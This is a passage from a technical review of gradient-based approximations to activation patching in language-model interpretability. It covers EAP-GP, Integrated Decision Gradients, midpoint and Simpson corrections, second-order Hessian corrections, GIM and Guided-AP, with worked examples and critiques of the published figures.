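| EAP-GP | 80.1 | 232.5 | 99.8 | 210.7 |

On indirect object identification, the gain over EAP-IG was 17.7 percentage points, but the method took nearly five times as long to run. The gains on greater-than and gender bias were small. When the circuits kept 1% of the edges or fewer, plain EAP scored zero on indirect object identification, partly because it often kept a head but none of the edges leading into it, and the researchers' clean-up step then deleted the head. Missing a few edges can therefore break a circuit that otherwise contains the right parts.

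Better circuits don't show that the new scores are closer to the intervention effects. An accurate average has to include the flat parts of the path. On the clipped ramp from 0 to 2, a method that skipped the plateau would get an average slope of 1 and estimate an effect of 2 instead of 1, the same overestimate as the starting gradient. The overestimate might still improve the ranking by moving saturated edges above unimportant ones.

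Completeness doesn't carry over to the formula as printed. Each step has length one regardless of k, so the path may not reach the corrupted activation after k steps. The score also multiplies by the straight-line difference instead of the distances the path covers.

Zhang and colleagues tried 3 to 20 steps and found that four or five were enough. More than five sometimes made the circuits worse, which they attribute to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted activation. Fixed-length steps could also overshoot. More steps should eventually bring the score from a properly weighted integral closer to the exact value, so a decline in circuit quality is another reason to treat these scores as rankings rather than estimates of Δ. Measured against the hand-found circuits, EAP-GP was clearly better on greater-than, but on indirect object identification it started out worse and was slightly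 better only at high recall.

### Sampling where the output changes

For image classifiers, Walker and colleagues keep the straight path but concentrate on the part where the class score changes. Their method, Integrated Decision Gradients, has two components.

The first method, adaptive sampling, runs the network at 50 evenly spaced blends of a black image and the photograph, which gives an interpolation curve for the whole input. It then distributes 50 gradient computations over the path in proportion to how much the score rises in each interval. In one example, 31 of the 50 fell in the first fifth of the path, where the score went from 0 to 7.2. The method weights each gradient by the length of path it represents, so the uneven spacing doesn't by itself bias the sum.

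The method's second component weights each gradient by the rate at which the output changes at that point on the path, so flat stretches contribute nothing. An ablation on ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, separates the effects of the two components. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image first, and a higher score is better. Deletion removes those pixels first, and a lower score is better.

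| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, even sampling | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients, adaptive sampling | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Weighted gradients, even sampling | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Weighted gradients, adaptive sampling | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Both ingredients help, but the weight helps more. With both, the method beat four other path methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, for every combination of three networks and four measures.

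The weight changes what the score means, though. If only one component moves and g(t) is the output at fraction t of the path, the score becomes the integral of g′(t)², which equals

Δ² + the variance of the slope along the path.

The score is 1 for a straight line that rises by 1, but 2 for the clipped ramp from 0 to 2, which also rises by 1. The ramp is therefore a counterexample to Walker and colleagues' claim that their method keeps the completeness of integrated gradients. To estimate Δ, a researcher should use the adaptive sampling without the weight. The extra variance term could indicate a changing slope, since it is zero only on a straight path.

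Adaptive sampling also relies on the output rising throughout. As printed, the algorithm gives no samples to an interval where the output falls. On the line with a bump, t + sin²(πt), it would skip most of the stretch from about 0.55 to 0.95, where the slope is negative, and so miss the cancellation that makes the gradient estimate look right. Plotting the outputs of the 50 preliminary forward passes would reveal the bump.

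### Errors at the starting point and at the midpoint

If a researcher can compute only one more gradient, halfway along the path is the natural place for it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derive how the error at the midpoint relates to the error at the starting point when the test set contains every pair of prompts in both directions.

Write g(t) = M(a + tδ), so that Δ is the integral of g′(t) from 0 to 1. The ordinary gradient estimate is the slope at the start, g′(0). In the reversed pair, the component starts at a + δ and changes by −δ. The metric is the logit of the new prompt's answer minus the logit of the original prompt's answer, so it changes sign too. The two signs cancel, and the estimate for the reversed pair is g′(1). Averaged over both directions, the starting-point estimate is

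[g′(0) + g′(1)] / 2,

which is the trapezoid rule for the integral. The midpoint is the same in both directions, so the midpoint estimate is g′(½), the midpoint rule.

To compare their errors, expand the slope around the midpoint, with s = t − ½ and all derivatives taken at t = ½:

g′(t) ≈ g′(½) + s g″ + ½ s² g‴.

- Over the whole path, s averages to 0 and s² to 1/12, so Δ ≈ g′(½) + g‴/24.
- At the two ends, s averages to 0 and s² is ¼, so the starting-point estimate is about g′(½) + g‴/8.

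Subtracting each estimate from Δ gives a disagreement of g‴/24 at the midpoint and g‴/24 − g‴/8 = −g‴/12 at the starting points. To leading order, the starting-point error is therefore −2 times the midpoint error. Adding one third of the starting-point estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate cancels both errors, which is Simpson's rule. (A correction that uses second derivatives at several steps pursues the same aim by other means.)

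The relation holds well only if the slope changes gently, as some of the earlier functions show. All the estimates in the table average over both directions.

| Function and move | Effect Δ | Starting-point estimate | Midpoint estimate | Ratio of errors | Simpson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−x), 0 → 1 | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.607 | −2.03 | 0.632 |
| 1 − exp(−5x), 0 → 1 | 0.993 | 2.517 | 0.410 | −2.61 | 1.113 |
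| Absolute value, 0.01 → −0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | −49 | 0.667 |
| Sigmoid, −10 → 10 | 1.000 | 0.0009 | 5 | −0.25 | 3.33 |
| Line with a bump, 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

The sigmoid is the most useful row because reversing the replacement didn't reveal the error there. The midpoint gradient gives an estimate of 5, while the starting-point gradient gives 0.0009, and this gap shows the non-linearity before anyone has run an intervention. The midpoint estimate is still wrong, and Simpson's rule is even less accurate than the starting-point estimate because the curve changes too abruptly for three gradients to capture. Like reversing the replacement, this check fails on the line with a bump.

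Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the relation on 13 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the state after the last layer at the final position, from which the model computes its answer. The starting-point and midpoint errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where both were non-zero. The median ratio of the midpoint error to the starting-point error was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5.

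This confirms the derivation in a setting where gradients already work well. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after the patched state, and the midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect in each of these models. The researchers excluded Gemma-2-9B because it applies a tanh to compress its final logits, which made the linear approximation noticeably less accurate.

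The relation also requires the patched state to contain everything that differs between the two prompts, as do the final state and all positions of one layer taken together. When the patch covers only a single head or edge, swapping the prompts also changes the curve g, so the factor of −2 need not appear unless the researcher uses an exact reversal on the original prompt. For a single edge, one forward pass with the full replacement gives Δ itself and takes less compute than the midpoint gradient, so the midpoint gradient is worth computing only to find where along the path the slope changes.

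## Downstream curvature in language models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Sampling gradients along the path shows where the slope changes, but every sample away from the starting value needs another run of the network. The second derivative at the starting value gives some of the same information. Zhang and Wang use it to flag unreliable gradient estimates and to correct them. They tested this on seven models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and 2.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and Llama-3.1-8B. They claim most of the error in attribution patching comes from non-linear operations after the patched component, rather than from the component's own activation function.

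### The second-order term and its remainder

The correction starts from the Hessian form of the disagreement,

E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt.

To separate what the starting value can reveal from what it can't, write the Hessian at each point as its value at a plus its change since then. The weights (1 − t) integrate to ½, so

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, where Φ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H]δ dt

and H is the Hessian at a. The corrected estimate is Δ̂ + ½δᵀHδ, and the remainder Φ is the error it leaves.

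Bounding Φ requires an assumption about how fast the curvature changes. Zhang and Wang assume that after a fraction t of the path, the Hessian has changed by at most L₃t‖δ‖, where L₃ is a constant and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Since t(1 − t) integrates to 1/6, this gives |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving the length of the patch divides the second-order term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. The correction therefore works well for short patches, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will for long ones.

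The test of the bound used estimates of L₃ from second derivatives at the start, middle and end of each path. The bound held for 82% of the head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would hold for every pair, but an estimate from three points can miss the place where curvature changes fastest. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where the median L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. The output of a first-layer head passes through the non-linear operations of all the later layers.

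### Hessian-vector products and their cost

A residual stream vector in GPT-2 has 768 entries, so its Hessian has about 590,000. A Hessian-vector product computes Hδ without building that matrix:

1. Run the network forward and backward, and keep a record of the backward pass so that it can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
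4. Take the dot product with δ and halve it to get the correction.

Zhang and Wang put the cost at about three times that of attribution patching. On Pythia-410M they measured 2.2 seconds per prompt against 0.8.

That price covers all components only if one product handles them together, and this changes the answer. Join the activation changes of all components into one long vector v. The part of the product that belongs to component i is then

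δᵢᵀ(Hv)ᵢ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other components j. Only the first term concerns an intervention on component i alone. For M = x · y, with both numbers going from 1 to 0, the gradient estimate for replacing x alone is exactly right at −1. The joint product adds a "correction" of ½ from the interaction with y, which turns a perfect estimate into one that is 50% off.

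Zhang and Wang prove their results for isolated components, but their appendix describes calculating the corrections for all components from one joint product. A separate product for each component would avoid interactions between components, but would need at least one more backward pass per component. Exact patching needs one forward pass per component and has no error to correct.

Random signs cancel the interactions on average. This method multiplies each δᵢ by +1 or −1 at random before computing the joint product, multiplies component i's part by the same sign, and averages over several draws. The component's own term remains because its sign is squared. Zhang and colleagues, who correct attribution patching with a few exact measurements, use estimators of this kind as a comparison. For M = x · y, each draw gives x a correction of ½ or −½, so a single draw is always off by ½, although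 the expected correction is the right value, 0.

The published timings and accuracies seem to come from different versions of the computation. For circuits in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang say they scored each edge in isolation, but they also report scoring 32,491 edges with 100 examples in 5.8 seconds. Scoring the edges separately in that time would require more than half a million products per second, and only a joint product could be that fast.

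### A score for unreliable estimates

The size of the second-order term means little without a scale, so Zhang and Wang divide it by the gradient estimate. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

Despite its name, a high score indicates an unreliable estimate. Since E is the second-order term plus Φ, the sizes of E and the second-order term differ by at most |Φ|. Dividing by |Δ̂| gives

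(1 − α)R ≤ |E|/|Δ̂| ≤ (1 + α)R, where α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|).

Here α is the largest possible remainder as a share of the second-order term. With R = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the error is between 15% and 45% of the estimate. If α is 1 or more, the lower limit isn't useful. α can't be computed from R alone, because L₃ depends on the curvature elsewhere on the path.

The hand-worked functions show how much this matters.

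| Function and move | Estimate Δ̂ | Effect Δ | Score R | Actual error, \|E\|/\|Δ̂\| | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x², 0.25 → −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 − exp(−5x), 1 → 0 | −0.034 | −0.993 | 2.5 | 28 | −0.118 |
| 1 − exp(−5x), 0 → 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −7.5 |
| Clipped ramp, 0 → 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Absolute value, 0.01 → −0.99 | −1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 | −1 |
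| Line with a bump, 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 0 | 10.9 |

For x², the curvature is constant, so the score equals the error and the correction is exact. For 1 − exp(−5x), the second derivative is −5 times the slope everywhere, so the score is 2.5 in both directions between 0 and 1, although one error is about 36 times the other. The score flags both errors correctly, but the corrections are poor. From 1 to 0 the corrected estimate is only 12% of the effect, and from 0 to 1 it has the wrong sign.

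The ramp and the absolute value are false passes because second derivatives miss kinks. Moving from 2 to 0 on the ramp, the estimate and the second-order term are both zero, and the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat an undefined score as infinite, which flags the component, but the correction still leaves the estimate at zero. This convention would also flag components that have no effect. True kinks are less of a concern in the tested models because their activation functions are smooth variants of ReLU, but a sharp bend far from the starting value causes the same failure.

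### Does the curvature come from later layers?

Zhang and Wang compared local and downstream curvature at MLP neurons, before the activation function. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, their local correction is ½f″(z)δ². They also computed the second derivative of the metric with respect to z through the whole network. This derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. The local correction left errors above 750%.

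But f″(z) isn't the activation function's contribution to the metric's curvature. With y = f(z) for the neuron's output, and M′ and M″ for the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to y, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′f″(z) + M″f′(z)².

The activation function contributes M′f″(z) to d²M/dz², and the rest of the network contributes M″f′(z)². Comparing f″(z) with d²M/dz² leaves out M′, which can differ in size and sign from neuron to neuron. If every later layer were linear, M″ would be zero and all the curvature would come from the activation function, but f″(z) could still be almost uncorrelated with d²M/dz². The ratio of the two also depends on the metric's units, since doubling the metric doubles d²M/dz² and leaves f″(z) unchanged.

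A better test in the appendix contradicts the main claim for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate was 35.2% for neurons taken before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons taken after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Setting a neuron's input to z + δ has the same effect on later layers as setting its output to f(z + δ). The two estimates differ only in whether they pass through the activation function, so that function must account for most of a typical neuron's error. The two Pythia-410M samples contained different numbers of neurons, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Kramár and colleagues avoided this error by taking neurons after the activation function.

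The claim must hold for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after it has mixed the value vectors, and that output enters the residual stream through a linear map. Any curvature must therefore arise later. The median error for heads was between 4.1% and 7.4% in four models. For whole residual streams, where δ is much larger, it was 45.4% in Pythia-410M and 42.1% in GPT-2.

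Features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break the residual stream into thousands of learned directions, are at the other extreme. At two layers of GPT-2, the gradient estimates for these features had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects even before correction. The correction reduced the estimates' average error, which was already small, by 81% to 86%.

### Comparison with the exact softmax

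Zhang and Wang call earlier fixes, including AtP*, structurally incomplete because they use only local curvature. The query-key correction in AtP* does rely on the gradient for later layers, but it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses no second derivative. Where the softmax causes the error, this can be far more accurate than a second-order term.

When a key's match score falls from 8 to −2 relative to its competitors, its attention weight changes by −0.880, but the gradient estimate is −0.003. Adding the second-order term changes the estimate to −0.020, about 2% of the true change, because the sigmoid's second derivative is also nearly zero on the plateau. The score used for flagging is 5, so the flag would be correct, but only the exact softmax gives the right change.

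The main comparison leaves out AtP* on the grounds that it works at a different level of detail. A smaller comparison that includes it, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, found an error for attention heads of 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the second-order correction. But these errors are for head outputs, which come after the softmax that AtP*'s query-key correction accounts for.

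Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe both of its steps differently from the original. They say that the query-key step linearises the backward pass through the softmax, and that GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes. If their code follows this description, the 2.9% figure measures a different method. A fair test would need to compare both corrections on queries and keys, with exact patching as the reference.

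### Detecting bad estimates in Pythia-410M

The score detected errors moderately well on 3,600 component-prompt pairs from Pythia-410M, which included both heads and neurons. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48, and its AUC for detecting errors above 50% was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the pairs, with a recall of 89% (the share of bad estimates that it flagged) and a precision of 36% (the share of flagged estimates that were bad). The share of bad estimates must then be 0.40 × 0.36 / 0.89, or about 16%. For every 1,000 pairs, this means:

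- 400 flagged estimates, of which 144 are bad and 256 are false alarms;
- 600 unflagged estimates, of which about 18 are bad.

An estimate that passes the check has a 3% chance of being bad, compared with 16% beforehand. The check is useful if the researcher can patch the 400 flagged components exactly. A flag is weak evidence of a problem, because nearly two thirds of flagged estimates have errors of 50% or less.

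These numbers are only loosely consistent. They imply that the score flagged 31% of the acceptable estimates. Joining the corresponding point on the ROC curve to the curve's two ends with straight lines gives an area of 0.79, so an AUC of 0.70 requires the curve to fall well below those lines elsewhere. According to the appendix, the same threshold also flags only 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M. If 16% were bad there too, the recall could be at most 43%. A different mixture of components might explain the gap, since heads have much smaller errors than neurons before the activation function, but Zhang and Wang don't offer this explanation.

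The appendix also reports a much higher AUC, above 0.97 in all evaluated models, for the upper three quartiles of components by length of δ or by size of the true effect. It doesn't explain how this fits with the AUC of 0.70, and the only visible difference is that the higher figure leaves out the lowest quartile.

That could be enough if the failures cluster there, which is plausible because a tiny error can exceed 50% of a tiny effect. Suppose three quarters of the bad estimates are in the lowest quartile, and the others score higher than 97% of the acceptable ones. For an overall AUC of 0.70, the bad estimates in the lowest quartile would have to score higher than 61% of the acceptable ones, which is only slightly better than chance. But if the bad estimates were spread evenly over the quartiles, the overall AUC would be at least 0.73, even if the score ranked every bad estimate in the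 lowest quartile below all the acceptable ones.

A researcher can set aside components with a small δ before patching them, since attribution patching already stores both activations. True effects are known only after patching each component, so the AUC above 0.97 in the quartiles of effect size depends on a selection that researchers couldn't make in advance.

### A head ranked 27th instead of 7th

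The score was most useful for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11). On 50 prompts for indirect object identification, exact patching gave this head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 would have missed it.

The second-order term is 0.230, so the score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. Adding this term to the original estimate of 0.174 gives 0.404, which moves the head up to 12th place. The remainder of 0.361 is larger than the second-order term, so α is above 1 for this head. The head was correctly flagged, but its score was much too low, because the true error was 3.4 times the original estimate.

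Zhang and Wang credit this head with improving the overlap between the estimated and true top heads at every cutoff they tried. It can't explain the rise from 80% to 90% for the top ten, because it still ranks 12th after the correction. But it could well explain the rise from 93–96% to 100% for the top 15, 20 and 26.

### How much the corrections help

The main comparison measures the average absolute error of the scores for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for nine of the fourteen combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients uses ten points here, and GIM is another gradient correction.

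| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
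| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

Zhang and Wang's results don't support their claim that one correction step lowers this error by 72% to 90% for attention heads. The median reduction over all fourteen combinations was about 26%, and on Pythia-410M the error more than doubled. The only reduction above 62% was on the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, from 7.4% to 0.6%, but Zhang and Wang note under the same table that this task doesn't work with Gemma because its tokeniser splits two-digit numbers.

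The 72% to 90% figure comes from a different measure in the appendix, based on the median error over all heads. In Pythia-410M, for example, that median fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. Most heads matter little to any one task, and their estimates were already close. The estimates improved much less for the five heads that matter most, which are the ones a researcher is most likely to write about.

### Splitting a long patch

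On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshoots, raising the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too long for the expansion at the starting point. Their remedy is to divide the path into K equal steps, compute a fresh gradient and second-order term at the start of each, and add up the results:

Δ̂ₖ = Σ [∇M(aⱼ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aⱼ)δ/(2K²)], where aⱼ = a + jδ/K and j runs from 0 to K − 1.

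With K steps, each step's remainder is smaller by a factor of K³, so the bound on the sum of the remainders falls as 1/K². For 1 − exp(−5x) from 0 to 1, the true effect is 0.993; one step gives −7.5, five give 0.79 and ten give 0.95. For the clipped ramp from 0 to 2, the second-order terms are all zero, so the method reduces to a sum of gradients, and five steps give 1.2 when the true effect is 1.

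In Pythia-410M, five steps of the multi-step method reduced the error to 18.0%. With the same number of backward passes, the method beat integrated gradients on two of nine tasks and statistically tied with it on the other seven. Zhang and Wang claim better accuracy than integrated gradients with 3.5 times less compute, comparing their 18.0% with the 18.5% that integrated gradients reached with 35 points. But integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with only 10 points, so the claimed saving depends on comparing against a setting that used more compute and was less accurate.

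The claim that integrated gradients is infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters is also questionable. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating each head separately at ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task. By their own count, the five-step correction also takes ten backward passes per head, yet they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction can be much faster only if it handles the heads jointly, which brings back the interaction terms. Every row of the comparison also needs exact patching results as a reference. For Llama's 1,024 heads, exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, far less work than the 10,240 backward passes of integrated gradients, so it is evidently feasible for attention heads in a model of this size.

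A third baseline, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice to score interactions between features. It did worse than the multi-step correction on all nine tasks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to its giving δᵀHδ a weight of ¼ instead of ½. But the full method also averages the gradient along the path, which supplies the other quarter. For x² from 0 to 1, the two parts each contribute ½, giving the correct effect of 1. The shortfall may therefore come from how the baseline combined the terms.

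### Errors that exact integration should remove

On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients both leave errors of about 41%. These errors are unexpected because exact integration for a single head leaves no error, which is why Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients the accuracy ceiling.

The two methods add up the path in different ways, so any error from using too few points would normally differ between them. Here their errors are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and they are similarly close on factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 32.1% and 32.0%. On Pythia-410M's indirect object task, the error of integrated gradients didn't shrink when the number of points rose from 10 to 35. This suggests that the sums have nearly converged, but to something other than the effect that exact patching measured.

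Zhang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy, which several mismatches could produce. If heads moved together along the path, the integrals would include interactions that exact patching of one head leaves out. The appendix describes such a joint computation for the second-order correction, but says that integrated gradients handled each head separately. The direction of the patch could also be a cause, because the introduction describes inserting clean activations into the corrupted run, while the notation goes from the clean activation to the corrupted one. If the code took gradients in one run and measured effects in the other, adding steps would not remove the discrepancy. Rounding could also contribute, because the forward passes used mixed precision and some prompts may have very small effects. An error in the measured effects would hurt all methods equally.

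The residual error is largest on factual recall, where the corrupted prompt has a random word at the third position. On indirect object identification, where the two prompts differ by a name swap, the error is about 3% to 7% in every model except Pythia-410M. This difference between tasks suggests that the error comes from the prompts or how the code patches them, but doesn't identify the specific cause.

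Integrating the gradient for a single head on a single prompt with more and more points, and comparing the total with one exact patch, would settle whether the implementation is at fault. If the gap doesn't go to zero, the two computations are not measuring the same intervention. Until someone does this, only the part of the error that integration removes, about 11 of the 52 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B, is good evidence of a changing slope.

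### GIM and the effect of one head

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang tested it. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, its error for the top five heads was 54.7%, three times that of attribution patching. Its overlap with the true top five was 74.8%, compared with 87.6% for attribution patching.

GIM was introduced for a different purpose in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which examines cases where several attention scores support the same output. Removing one score has little effect because the softmax shifts attention to the others, but removing the two largest together has more effect than the sum of removing each separately. The paper found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. GIM changes the softmax gradient to approximate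 the joint effect.

An estimate of the joint effect should differ from the effect of one head, so a large error on the single-head effect doesn't mean that the method estimates the joint effect badly. In the original tests, GIM found more faithful circuits than other methods on a measure that keeps the sign of the scores, and did about as well as EAP-IG on a measure that uses only their size.

GIM's results for single heads also depend on which heads are included in the error. In the 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but it raised the error for the top five heads on all three of that model's tasks. The second-order correction is better suited to questions about isolated effects, and it can also help with circuits. Zhang and Wang tested the five-step version on six combinations of model and task from a public benchmark, and it beat both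 EAP and EAP-IG on both faithfulness measures in five of them. The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the signed measure and the five-step version scored 2.15 (higher is better).

### Screening, flagging and correcting

Zhang and Wang combine these tools into a three-stage workflow: screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with a score above a threshold, and apply the second-order correction only to the flagged ones. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, they report that a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, the workflow flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and the median error fell by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1% respectively.

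Correcting only the flagged components saves no compute, because the score is the correction divided by the estimate. A researcher who has scored every component has already computed δᵀHδ for each one and only needs to add half of it to the estimate. Correcting only the flagged components does avoid small changes to estimates that were already good.

The workflow makes more sense if exact patching replaces the last stage. The score would be estimated for all components at once using random signs, then used to choose which ones to patch. Flagging components by score can catch false negatives like L4H11, because a small Δ̂ in the denominator raises the score as long as the second-order term isn't equally small.

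Based on the detection figures from Pythia-410M, patching the flagged 40% of components would find 89% of the bad estimates, compared with 40% for a random selection of the same size. The gain is real but limited, and it requires more than a third of the compute needed to patch everything. Random signs would add noise to the score, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. A component on a long plateau would still go unflagged if its estimate were tiny but not zero and the curve were almost straight at the starting value, so a random sample of unflagged components should also be patched. Measurements from that sample can also be used to learn corrections for unpatched components.

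## Errors that recur across components and prompts

A sample of exact patches shows how large the errors of gradient estimates are. If those errors follow a pattern, the sample can also help correct the estimates of components that nobody has patched. Zhang and colleagues, whose test of AtP* on Gemma-2-9B came up earlier, built a method called Guided-AP on this idea. They had noticed three patterns in the errors E = Δ − Δ̂, which they illustrate on GPT-2:

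- Four components carried 80% of the total error.
- On a single prompt, the errors tended to share a sign.
- A component's error on one set of prompts resembled its error on other prompts for the same task.

### Correcting the estimates on one prompt

On a single prompt, Guided-AP relies on the shared sign. In the main experiments, it had a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons. The steps are:

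1. Compute the gradient estimate for every neuron in the layer, and sort the neurons by the absolute size of the estimate.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight groups of equal size.
3. Draw eight neurons at random from each group and patch them exactly. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median of the pilot's errors to the estimate of every neuron that is still unmeasured.

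The baseline spends the same compute on patching the largest estimates and leaves the rest alone.

An invented example with ten components and four exact patches shows how the two differ. A researcher would not know the values in the last two columns in advance.

| Component | Estimate Δ̂ | Effect Δ | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.90 | −0.78 | 0.12 |
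| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| F | −0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| I | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| J | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The absolute errors add up to 1.81. Patching the components with the four largest estimates, A to D, reduces the total to 0.59. Guided-AP instead splits the components into two groups of five and patches one drawn from each, for example D and H, whose median error is 0.09. It uses the other two patches on A and B. Adding this median to the six remaining estimates reduces the total error to 0.09.

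Now suppose the researcher patches A to D and learns the shift from those four. Their median error is −0.15, so the shift moves the other six estimates the wrong way and leaves a total error of 1.49, which is worse than no shift. A random pilot can also give a bad shift by chance. If it had contained A instead of D, the median would have been −0.26 and the total error 2.17. This is much less likely with a pilot of 64, because about half of the pilot would have to be unusual to move the median far.

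Zhang and colleagues show that the improvement over the baseline equals the error that the best possible shift would remove, minus the error added by estimating that shift from a pilot, minus the error that the displaced patches would have removed. In the example, this is 0.56 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.50. The method therefore improves on the baseline when the unmeasured errors are similar and the pilot takes few patches away from components with large errors.

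### Results on Gemma and Qwen

The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error compared with the baseline at the same running time. The 64-bit column gives results for the same estimates scored against effects whose final step, from the last hidden state to the logits, used higher numerical precision. The last column gives the error after a shift learned from the 256 largest estimates, relative to the error from patching those components without a shift, which is set to 1. The Qwen values in that column are calculated from reductions that Zhang and colleagues report at equal numbers of patches.

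| Model | Task | Reduction (%) | Reduction, 64-bit scoring (%) | Error with shift from largest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Indirect object | 17.4 | 10.1 | 1.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 26.2 | 23.4 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Subject-verb agreement | 19.9 | 15.4 | 1.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | Indirect object | 24.0 | 21.0 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Factual | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | Subject-verb agreement | 10.9 | 4.1 | 3.61 |
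| Qwen3-32B | Indirect object | 17.3 | 13.6 | 2.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | Factual | 17.5 | 8.2 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | Subject-verb agreement | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.92 |

Guided-AP lowered the error in all nine settings, though the Qwen3-32B result for indirect objects comes from only ten prompt groups. Learning the shift from the largest estimates raised the error in eight of the nine, nearly fourfold in the worst case. Both methods used 256 exact patches and a median, so the difference in results came from which components supplied the errors for the median.

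On Gemma, a plain random pilot sample did about as well as one stratified by estimate size. Using the median instead of the mean mattered much more. With a pilot of 16 on subject-verb agreement, the median lowered the error by 18.1% and the mean by only 1.8%, because a few large errors can dominate a mean.

These experiments also limit the claim that a few components account for most of the error. On 30 prompt groups per task, Zhang and colleagues applied integrated gradients separately to each of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Using eight integration points instead of four changed nothing, so the correction had probably removed nearly all the error in those neurons. Yet 89% of the layer's total error remained on indirect object identification, 96% on factual completion and 66% on subject-verb agreement. Most of the error was therefore in neurons with smaller estimates.

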